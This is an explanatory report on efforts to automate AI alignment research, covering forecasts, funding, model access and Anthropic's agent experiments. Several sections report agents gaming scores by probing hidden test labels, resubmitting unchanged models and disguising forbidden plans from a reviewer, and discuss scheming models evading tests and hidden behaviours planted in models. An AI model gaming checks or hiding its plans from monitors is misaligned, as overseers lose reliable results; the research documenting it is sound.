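Outside groups have more reason to hurry if automation will speed up capabilities research before safety research. In January 2026, the researcher Jan Wehner forecast that most areas of capabilities research would become ten times as fast before safety research did, meaning that a field would make as much progress in one year with AI as in ten years with current tools.

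Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for work that AI should speed up sooner. He gave the most weight to the quality of feedback and to how far progress depends on labour rather than compute. The other factors were the need for insight, the length of tasks, the available data, companies' incentives, and the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage the work. He combined his own ratings with those of three AI models, giving his own more weight.

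| Research area | Type | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (the software around a model) | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Dangerous capability evals | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (containing models that may be misaligned) | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
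| Pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The average score is 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety. Pretraining scores low because it needs so much compute, while safety research depends more on labour, which AI can supply.

The scores only give an order, so the gap between the averages could mean months or years. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and says it is sensitive to the weights he chose. Leaving out the risk of scheming narrows the gap only to about 0.9, but leaving out feedback quality almost closes it, with averages of 6.0 for capabilities and 5.9 for safety. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the claim that safety researchers find it harder to tell whether they are making progress.

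One commenter expected capabilities researchers to lose some of this advantage. Once models can do most week-long tasks, testing whether a new model is better may take weeks, while many alignment experiments will still work with tasks that last minutes or hours. Capabilities researchers would then need quick substitutes for their slow tests, as safety researchers often do now.

To address the low scores, Wehner wants safety researchers to turn more of their problems into things they can measure, for example by deliberately training misaligned models to test methods on. He also wants them to write detailed project proposals for agents, publish their failed experiments, and build a benchmark for automated safety research. He is most enthusiastic about people building the tools directly, because they will run into the practical problems and can then fix them.

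He would also have companies use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model. In those six months, safety teams would do nine months' work at the old pace, and capabilities teams, who would get the new model a month later, would do eight and a half. The policy would improve the ratio of safety to capabilities work by about 6%, and by more if models improved faster.

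### Join a lab or build outside

A commenter on Hobbhahn's post asked whether starting a new organisation would achieve more than doing the same work at a major lab. Another commenter, who was raising money for such an organisation, replied that people rarely ask this about interpretability or evals, although labs and several outside groups work on both. The counter-argument was that automation is different because it needs frontier models and a lot of compute and tooling, so people who want to work on it might do better to join a lab's safety team first.

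The fundraiser thought outsiders could get all of these. Grantmakers, governments and cloud companies could together provide several million dollars' worth of compute, and outside groups already got frontier models early enough. They lacked the infrastructure to use the models well, which could take more than two years to build. With good infrastructure, a current model might do as much as the next generation would without it. The fundraiser also doubted that labs would help other groups automate their own research plans.

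Events in 2026 have supported the fundraiser's optimism about money. Resolution, a new nonprofit first called Sequent, plans to automate both theoretical and experimental alignment research. Its founders come from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, and it hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and compute needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. The full $160 million would pay for 64 organisations of the size Hobbhahn proposed.

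Such a grant can buy agents on the scale that labs use them. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of inference a day in October. At that rate, 60 people working 250 days a year would spend $36 million a year, or a third of the guaranteed money. The grant won't pay for large training runs, which Resolution has ruled out.

Labs also fund outside work, on a smaller scale. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers, arguing that no single organisation can ensure that advanced AI is safe.

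### Getting the strongest models

The claim that outsiders get frontier models early enough has held up less well. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI was planning to offer a similar model only to selected companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how, by June, security companies and critical infrastructure operators were scrambling for access and the labs were deciding who got it.

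There is still a precedent for what Hobbhahn and Wehner want in cybersecurity, where the labs gave trusted defenders stronger models than everyone else could use. A commenter on *Model access for third parties* knew of no similar programme that lifted the limits on AI research.

Other commenters there said safeguards got in the way of their work. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for research on AI control. A researcher at Forethought found that Fable blocked their conceptual work reasonably often. Apollo Research had no access to a version of Fable without its strict limits on AI research. METR did get a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards so that it could evaluate the model, but permission to study a model doesn't necessarily include permission to use it for months of other research.

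Joining a lab may not secure access either, although these problems seem to favour it. One commenter pointed out that most safety researchers at frontier labs will probably not be at the leading one when the work matters most. Even the leading lab might restrict its best model to a small group of employees. On this view, safety researchers inside the labs also have reason to want good outside access.

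OpenAI has offered privileged access before. In December 2024, its *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply to test its next frontier models. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The pilot that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026).

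Apollo planned to send six researchers to spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models might secretly act against users. OpenAI said it would provide models, training records, monitoring information and compute. But Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said the company was limiting the work to one part of one model's training, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce, another evaluator in the programme, also said it had less access than an employee would.

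EconoTimes also reported in December that Anthropic had introduced a 14-day interval before anyone can use newly trained frontier models for research. An interval like this would give safety research a lead only if safety teams were exempt. Under the assumptions above for Wehner's one-month policy, a two-week lead would improve the ratio by about 3%.

Better security might persuade labs to share more. Resolution expects that it may need strong security to get the newest models. It gives this as a reason to build one large organisation, which can spread the cost of security over many projects. The same security could make it harder for Resolution to share its automation tools with smaller groups.

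### What outside groups have built

By October 2025, the idea had attracted enough interest for 52 researchers and founders to attend a symposium on technical ways to speed up safety research, which *Technical Acceleration Methods for AI Safety* describes. The startup Coordinal Research was already working on this kind of automation. Its founders wanted a researcher to be able to type a request, such as "replicate this published result with one change", and get back code, experimental results and a report.

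Coordinal raised $125,000 in 2025. In early 2026, its remaining founder spent about $30,000 on compute to improve its agents on RE-Bench, using Claude Sonnet 4. Within a month the average score rose from 0.55 to 1.62, where 1 matches the benchmark's reference solutions. But a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. Coefficient Giving turned down a proposed $1 million budget in April, citing too little research experience, and the founder wound the company down.

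Coordinal's founder concluded that labs and makers of agent software build most such tools by default, and faster than an outside group can. Claude Code had made an early version of Coordinal's software redundant, and newer models soon matched the software's RE-Bench scores. Coordinal's failure is evidence against the claim that general infrastructure would remain the missing part for long. But Coordinal also had little money and went through two splits between cofounders, so its failure doesn't show that a well-funded group would fail.

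Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team works outside the labs, built a system called ARCH. In each run, four to six Claude agents work on one task for about 16 hours. They submit findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scores each finding against a hidden measure and posts the scores on a leaderboard. The agents can read and comment on one another's findings.

ARCH has produced at least one notable result, a way to give a model a hidden behaviour that random fine-tuning doesn't remove. In other runs, agents resubmitted nearly identical work, hoping for a lucky score. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a run produces a couple of hundred findings, and the team struggles to judge how good they are. Its best method so far is to copy an agent's conversation partway through and ask the copy what it is trying to achieve. The team plans to release ARCH and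 wants to collect logs from other groups.

Labs have also supplied some infrastructure. With its paper *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic released the software that runs its automated alignment researchers so that others can build on it. An outside group can now start with this software and spend its time on the tasks and measures, though it still has to adapt the software to its own questions. This partly answers the worry that labs won't help with other groups' research.

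Resolution expects much of its own automation to be mundane, such as writing prompts for Codex and Claude Code and building tools that let a model check its work against another company's model. It wants to combine theory and experiments to filter out false progress. Its founders chose not to join a lab partly because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They are not confident that automation will work in time.

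### Tools that also speed up capabilities

Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought thinks outside groups should mostly not work on automating alignment experiments. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) argues that automating these experiments takes nearly the same abilities as automating capabilities research, so speeding it up is not a priority. But he expects a great many automated experiments, which makes it more important to specify what they should measure.

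This objection applies to Coordinal's best result, since RE-Bench measures skill at machine learning research in general. It applies much less to Hobbhahn's evals and monitoring environments, because Cotton-Barratt counts the design of measures as conceptual work. Hobbhahn notes that small changes would turn the environments into training environments for alignment, but a capabilities team might also use some of them to train more capable agents.

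A commenter on Hobbhahn's post had a different worry. If researchers automated alignment experiments very successfully without better theory, they might set off recursive self-improvement with no framework that would still work for superintelligence. The commenter thought automated interpretability was especially likely to cause this, presumably because understanding how a model works can also help people improve it.

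Wehner admits that safety tools carry a significant risk of speeding up capabilities, but believes they would help safety much more, though he doesn't estimate by how much. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that safety researchers make 20 units of progress in the year before a dangerous model arrives. If a tool made safety research 20% faster and capabilities research 2% faster, the model would arrive about a week earlier, but safety researchers would have made 23.5 units of progress by then.

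Outside groups can also limit who gets their tools. Hobbhahn suggests giving new technology first to trusted partners who work on defence. The commenter who was raising money had kept an early proposal private because it could be dual-use. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, but only after checking whether a result could also help capabilities research.

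## Whether automated experiments advance alignment research

Outside groups can rely on the labs' research agents if the agents help alignment as much as capabilities. Otherwise, safety research will fall further behind as the agents improve. In two experiments from 2026, researchers at Anthropic had agents work on alignment problems with a numerical score, and the agents made rapid progress. Much of alignment research has no such score, so the value of this progress depends partly on whether it carries over to work that people judge in other ways.

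### From scores to arguments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. This matters for automation because developers who can tell good work from bad can train a model on their judgments, or keep adjusting the model until its work improves.

Research is easiest to evaluate when a single measure, such as a language model's loss, shows whether a change helped. He calls this "number-go-up" work. Capabilities research has a lot of it, and alignment research has some. For example, a team can try to lower the rate at which a model cheats on coding tests or flatters its users.

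Carlsmith's next category is normal science. Researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. They can't answer these questions with a single number, but they can find mistakes by running further experiments or checking the mathematics. He places much alignment research in this category. For example, researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. People can disagree about why, but each explanation predicts what would happen with different training data, and researchers can test those predictions.

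That leaves conceptual research, which people judge by argument. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and futurism. In alignment, conceptual work includes identifying how future systems might be dangerous and deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe. The category depends on how the work can be checked, not on how much thought it takes. Carlsmith excludes relativity, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions. A question can also change category, as some ideas about deceptive AI did when models became capable enough for experiments.

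He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment, because experimental sciences have a good record of settling disputes, much better than that of philosophers and futurists. A team can usually rerun a capabilities experiment ruined by a flawed judgement, but wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe may not leave a second chance.

### How experiments could help with conceptual work

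Experiments can't settle a purely conceptual argument, but Carlsmith thinks they can improve the methods people use to judge one. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers can pick questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. Automated researchers could then run a great many debates under different rules and find out which rules most often lead judges to the correct answer.

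He suggests similar tests for harder material. Physicists who don't know string theory could work with an AI that is competent in it and try to reproduce recent results the AI has had no access to. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether a method helps readers find them. If a method works whenever someone knows the answer, people have some reason to trust it on questions nobody has answered.

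Experiments can also show how an AI's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels one and two but not at level three. They train a model on level one and test it on level two. A good result is evidence that the model will also do well on level three, though this is an extrapolation. The evidence would be worthless if the model were scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), because it could behave well at every level people can check.

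Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that these methods would be enough to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. That AI could then help with the remaining conceptual work. He argues that this isn't circular, because building an AI that can do physics doesn't necessarily require much new physics. But people would still have to decide whether to trust the AI with the work, which he accepts is partly a conceptual question.

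### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI that is more capable than they are (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, April 2026). A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the intended task without picking up the weak model's errors.

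The main task was to say which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the student with two reference points:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student trained on the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0 if it is right 60% of the time and 1 if it is right 80% of the time.

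Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23, which would be an accuracy of 64.6% in the example. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached a PGR of 0.97, which would be an accuracy of 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in chips and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

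Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the people had. Making them follow a fixed sequence of steps also held them back. When they could choose their own steps, they tested an idea with little compute before starting a full training run.

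One of their methods, which scored 0.78, uses several wordings of a prompt to have the untrained student choose an answer. It compares these choices with the teacher's labels to estimate when the teacher tends to be wrong, then corrects the labels accordingly. It trains the student on the corrected labels and uses the improved student to correct them again.

The comparison with people somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The two researchers tuned existing methods for a week, while the agents had far more working time and could invent new methods. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from choosing whatever happened to suit the test data.

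### How the agents gamed the first score

Wen and colleagues tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but they foresaw none of the tricks the agents found. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the teacher because the most common answer was usually right. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Both tricks gave correct labels, but neither would help someone supervise an AI whose answers they couldn't check.

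Agents worked out some of the hidden test labels. An agent would change a single prediction and resubmit the whole set, and if the score rose, the new prediction was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation.

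Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified entries in which agents used tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. Patches led to new tricks, so the team recommends testing agents' methods on entirely new data.

The team did this with two methods found on the chat task. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse, because it relied heavily on the untrained student's guesses, which were poor for code.

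A trial of the label-correcting method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less successful. Researchers used Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and the team suspects that it asked for them too simply. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list it at 0.78, well below their best. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would work at that scale.

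Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that the result does not mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. Still, the result suggests one way to extend automation to problems that suit it less well. If a weak-to-strong method worked across many fields, researchers could use it to train agents to judge work that people struggle to grade, such as a plan for a research project.

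### Reducing ten alignment failures

The second experiment dealt more directly with how models behave. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They invented training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. They could not train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

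Before a trial, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. The system then locked the paper so the agent couldn't change its rationale after the result came in. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked that the code followed the rules, and a further check compared the code with the paper.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed on each one. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root. A method that closed 50%, 40% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score 27%, while an ordinary average would be 33%. If a method made no improvement on just one benchmark, its combined score would be zero, so an agent couldn't get a high score by doing well on an easy test and neglecting the rest.

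The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap. Small models often state a fact correctly when asked plainly, then contradict it when a user presses them or slips in a false claim. The agent trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave when asked plainly. It also wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true claim and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to correct falsehoods rather than simply contradict the user. The best method for sycophancy closed only about 26% of the gap.

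### The human baseline and the cost

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They averaged 2.5 years' experience in the field and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the best human and agent ideas were both based on training the model towards its own honest answers.

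The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates its score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the results. The search seems to need little human guidance, since agents did no better in 30 further runs that each started from a human idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

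Agents were also cheap. Model fees were about $4 per agent-hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting chips. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so eight hours of work on one idea cost $1,200.

A monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, as agents did in InnovationEval. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. The figure is a minimum because it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The researchers also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

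### Whether the improvements held

The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and talks to the model, and a judge scores the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The trained models did better on almost every failure.

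This is better evidence than the benchmark scores, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. It also shows that a large gain on benchmarks can correspond to a smaller one elsewhere. The winning deception method lowered the Petri score from 7.5 to 5.7, only about a quarter of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the ranking did just as well, at 5.4. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with a middling method and to 2.1 with the winner. The team audited only four methods for each failure, too few to tell whether further benchmark gains stop improving the Petri score.

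How well a method appeared to work depended heavily on the choice of tests. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. That result alone would have made the problem look mostly solved. On two other benchmarks, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, and the negative figure means the model did worse than before training.

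Some safety gains made the models less useful. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their tests were too small to detect moderate losses. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by around ten points or more on five of them. In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring model reached 48 out of 100 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best acceptable model reached 22.

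The test most relevant to a lab used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours designing training data for it. After training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

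That is an impressive result for so little data, but here the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri no longer provided an independent check. The early model had already learned from some alignment data, and Anthropic's full training presumably addresses many problems besides these ten. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive later reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a lab would need to know before relying on them.

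Even so, a lab could already use such agents to reduce a failure that it can measure well. The agents can't do this for a failure that nobody has discovered, because it has no benchmark. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each trial would take far longer than half an hour. The researchers therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, as Wehner also forecast.

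### Why a safety assessment is harder to automate

A lab has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI were mainly concerned with this decision when they warned in May 2026 that automated research could mislead a lab even without sabotage. In their scenario, each generation of AI helps people study the next, and the research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming.

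The argument concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can't easily define what a bus looks like, but they can tell whether a photograph contains one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgement is also systematically wrong. More reviewers may not help, because they may all make the same mistake.

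One such task is deciding what a test shows about real behaviour. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Chen and colleagues chose failures that have benchmarks partly so that a fixed test, rather than a person's open-ended judgement, would decide whether a method worked. That makes the search for methods safer to automate, but someone still has to judge what a better deception score shows about a model in use.

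An assessment can also go wrong when it combines evidence from several studies. Suppose a lab starts out thinking there is an even chance that a model is scheming. It runs ten studies, each twice as likely to give a reassuring result if the model is safe than if it is scheming, and all ten are reassuring. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption and would succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as one study, and the chance of scheming is one in three. Treating them as independent would then understate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 300, even if no individual study contained an error.

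Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can produce more research than anyone has time to read. AI may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

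In most sciences, later experiments correct bad judgements. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in an aether that carried light, and then abandoned it. But a lab that wrongly trusts a dangerous model may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is. Some of the problems have partial remedies. For instance, a lab could have another company's model check the work, which would reduce the errors that come from shared weights but do less about assumptions that the whole field shares. Debate and similar methods, which Carlsmith hopes experiments will improve, break a hard question into easier ones, but existing versions have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and depend on one another.

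### What result would show transfer

To show that progress on scored experiments carries over to fuzzy tasks, researchers need some fuzzy tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose using questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or finished research projects too recent for the agents to have seen. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, helped by agents, look for them.

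Suppose researchers prepare 40 safety assessments and plant a serious flaw in 20 of them. Experts find 18 of the flaws, and non-experts working alone find 8. The non-experts then get help from agents trained only on tasks with clear scores. If they find 17 flaws without raising many more false alarms, the agents' training has carried over to this task. If they still find 8 but are more confident in their verdicts, the agents have made the problem worse.

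The April experiment's score, PGR, could measure the same thing. Non-experts would label research plans as good or bad, and a strong model would learn from those labels using one of the agents' methods. A PGR near 1 would mean that the model judged plans almost as well as if it had learned from experts' labels. The agents would have to develop the method on other tasks and could not have repeated access to the answers, or they might game this score as well.

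In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, which was close to the test with finished projects, experts rejected both of the agents' papers. The result shows how far the agents fell short, but because they had no special training for such work, it doesn't show whether training on scored tasks would help.

Even a good result would depend on the experts being right. Where the whole field is mistaken, a model that repeated the experts' error would get a perfect score. Finished projects avoid this problem when later experiments have settled the answer. Human experts also can't supply the answers for AI that surpasses them all, so researchers would need evidence that the benefit persists as tasks get harder and models get stronger. That includes evidence from a frontier model, where the April trial found no clear gain.

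## Work that the labs may leave undone

Labs may have little reason to improve AI's judgement on strategic and conceptual questions, because the answers are hard to check. They have plenty of reason to measure how much of their research AI does, but they also have an interest in how the public sees the result. Outside groups could therefore contribute to both kinds of work without competing to build the best research agent.

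### Why judgement matters before people defer to AI

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny make the case for better judgement in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026. They consider a lab that defers to AI, letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, make the strategic decisions and manage outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned model. They expect competition to make this increasingly hard to avoid. They think deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and would much prefer to gain time, but a lab that can't do so may, in their view, have no better option.

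Much of the danger is that the AI might be scheming, but an honest AI could also give bad advice. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of a reckless competitor and asks its AI whether to spend that time on alignment or on a stronger model. No experiment can settle this beforehand, and the lab would get no clear signal if the answer were wrong. An AI that has practised only on tasks with clear scores may answer such questions badly while sounding plausible and confident.

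Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want AI to be good at messy conceptual work, including foreseeing safety problems and making strategic decisions with little feedback. It must also use these skills in people's interests when people can't check the results. An AI that started out good enough at this could then make its successor better at it. The researchers are fairly confident that something like this "Basin of Good Deference" exists, but they don't know how hard it is to reach.

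Keeping each generation of models good enough to defer to safely takes research beyond what makes them more capable. Suppose a lab can reach the next level of capability in two months. If safe deference adds half as much work as the capabilities research, the lab needs three months with the same staff and chips. If it adds ten times as much, the lab needs 22 months, and a competitor that skips the extra work will probably overtake it. Greenblatt and Stastny expect this burden to shrink as AI labour becomes abundant, because the extra work should depend less on compute than capabilities research does. They guess that AI with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month.

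It would be safer for a lab to hand its research over to AI that is barely capable enough, since stronger models are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. Such an AI would think no better than top human experts, though perhaps more than 30 times as fast. If a model's judgement lags behind its coding, the lab has to keep building stronger models until the judgement is adequate, and ends up trusting a more dangerous model than it would have needed if judgement had developed sooner.

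### How to train and test it

Greenblatt and Stastny have a hurried lab in mind, so they concentrate on fairly ordinary methods carried out with huge amounts of supervised AI labour. When no single AI is reliable enough to check a piece of work, a lab could have many different AIs check it, though this would slow the work somewhat. It could also hand tasks over to AI one at a time. For example, people could keep making the strategic decisions while AI takes over the research, until a later model has good enough judgement for both.

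Testing is harder, because a test of behaviour can mislead if the model is scheming or recognises that it is being tested. Greenblatt and Stastny assume that the lab deals with these problems separately. Even then, the tasks that people can check are very different from those the AI will face after the handover, so the lab has to extrapolate. The lab may be able to improve a model's judgement without being able to tell when that judgement is good enough. Greenblatt and Stastny concede that their account doesn't make clear exactly what safe deference requires.

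*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an online essay, considers how a lab might train an AI to do research. Training on people's ratings would probably produce work that only looks good, and real results take too long to serve as a reward.

The essay suggests training models on a mixture of tasks that reward good habits, such as checking their work, considering other approaches and making predictions. The hope is that these habits carry over to research that nobody can grade. Chatbots are a partial precedent, since they learned to hold a conversation from a combination of training methods even though nobody has a formula for scoring conversations.

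### Whether the labs will do this anyway

The same essay argues that labs will work hard on this problem for their own reasons, since capabilities teams also need research taste to choose good questions and measures. They can easily see whether a number went up, but they first have to choose the right number. ChatGPT became sycophantic when OpenAI trained it too closely on what users liked, and Meta's Llama 4 did better on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, than it did in ordinary use.

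On this view, safety research is harder to judge than other research only at the last step, when someone must decide whether a method would keep a superintelligent AI safe. Researchers can judge whether a paper is technically correct, or whether a tool works under stated assumptions, as well as they can in other fields. Distant goals cause a similar problem in medicine, since nobody can train an AI by waiting to see whether each of its ideas cures Alzheimer's.

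This is a good reason to expect labs to work on research taste in general, but a weaker reason to expect them to work on the last step, which matters most when a lab decides whether to trust its own model. A company soon notices if its AI picks poor experiments, because they slow down the next product, but it may suffer no harm from an AI that overlooks a gap in a safety argument until something goes wrong. The essay also accepts that labs might build superintelligence before they solve the problem, in which case AI would have sped up capabilities research somewhat more than safety research.

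Outside groups can do part of this work without frontier models. They can write hard questions, collect expert answers and test public models on them. A set of 300 questions would cost $450,000 if each took ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Africa's advice that his team should concentrate on formalisation and judgement also supports this, since people who do such work are well placed to write the questions.

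Good questions also need good scoring. A commenter on the essay who had built several systems that optimise a score said that almost all of them ended up cheating. Each system looked finished on the first day and then took about a month to correct. More chips don't replace this slow work. But an outside group can't train a frontier model on its questions, so they will affect the strongest models only if a lab chooses to use them.

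### Whether better judgement is dangerous

If capabilities researchers need the same taste as safety researchers, a good training set for taste will speed up both. The essay's argument therefore makes it look as if outside work is less necessary and gives safety less of an advantage over capabilities. An outside group can reduce this problem by focusing on the skills that capabilities teams need least, such as noticing which dangers a set of safety tests misses.

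Some people who accept the case for improving models' judgement also fear that better judgement would make misaligned models more dangerous. A model that reasons well about vague questions may think harder about its own goals, discover that they conflict with what people want, and plan better ways to evade the tests. One reply is that a lab could then defer to a weaker model, which would be worse at hiding its reasoning.

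Whether that reply works depends on what the lab does with the improvement. Suppose a lab will defer to a model only if it scores 100 on judgement, and its models' judgement scores are 80% of their general ability scores, so it has to build a model with a general ability of 125. If better training makes the two scores equal, the lab can stop at 100. But if it keeps training until a fixed date and reaches 125 anyway, its model scores 125 on judgement instead of 100 and is otherwise as capable as it would have been without the better training. The safety gain is real only if the lab is willing to stop early, which competition discourages.

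The benefit is also smaller if people never defer to the AI. They would still check everything it did, so their checking speed would limit how much its better judgement could achieve. A scheming model, however, would still benefit from the extra skill.

### What to measure about automated research

Measuring research automation carries less of this risk. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed metrics to track how much of the research AI does, whether safety research is keeping up, and whether people can still oversee the process. They define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and free people to review them. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to review and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need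 to spot mistakes.

| Metric | What it could reveal | What outside groups could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys of productivity | Whether AI helps safety teams as much as others | Design the survey |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | How much people have delegated | Design the survey |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people still have time for oversight | Build time-tracking software |
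| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff | Estimate it from public sources |
| Distribution of compute | What the chips are doing | Estimate it from public sources |
| Capital share of spending | Whether money is moving from people to machines | Check figures, given access |
| Incidents of AI subversion | How often AI undermines control | Investigate, given access |

The last two entries in the right-hand column go beyond what Chan and colleagues recommend for outside groups. The researchers suggest that governments collect both metrics confidentially. Their list also includes retrospective reviews of how well oversight worked, which they expect to require the most effort from companies.

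Capital share shows why no single metric is enough. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on compute, a capital share of 75%. The next year it spends $1.2 billion on staff and $6.8 billion on compute, raising the share to 85%. Agents may have taken over much of the work, since the lab pays for their labour as compute. But the same people might instead be running larger experiments, or chips might have become more expensive.

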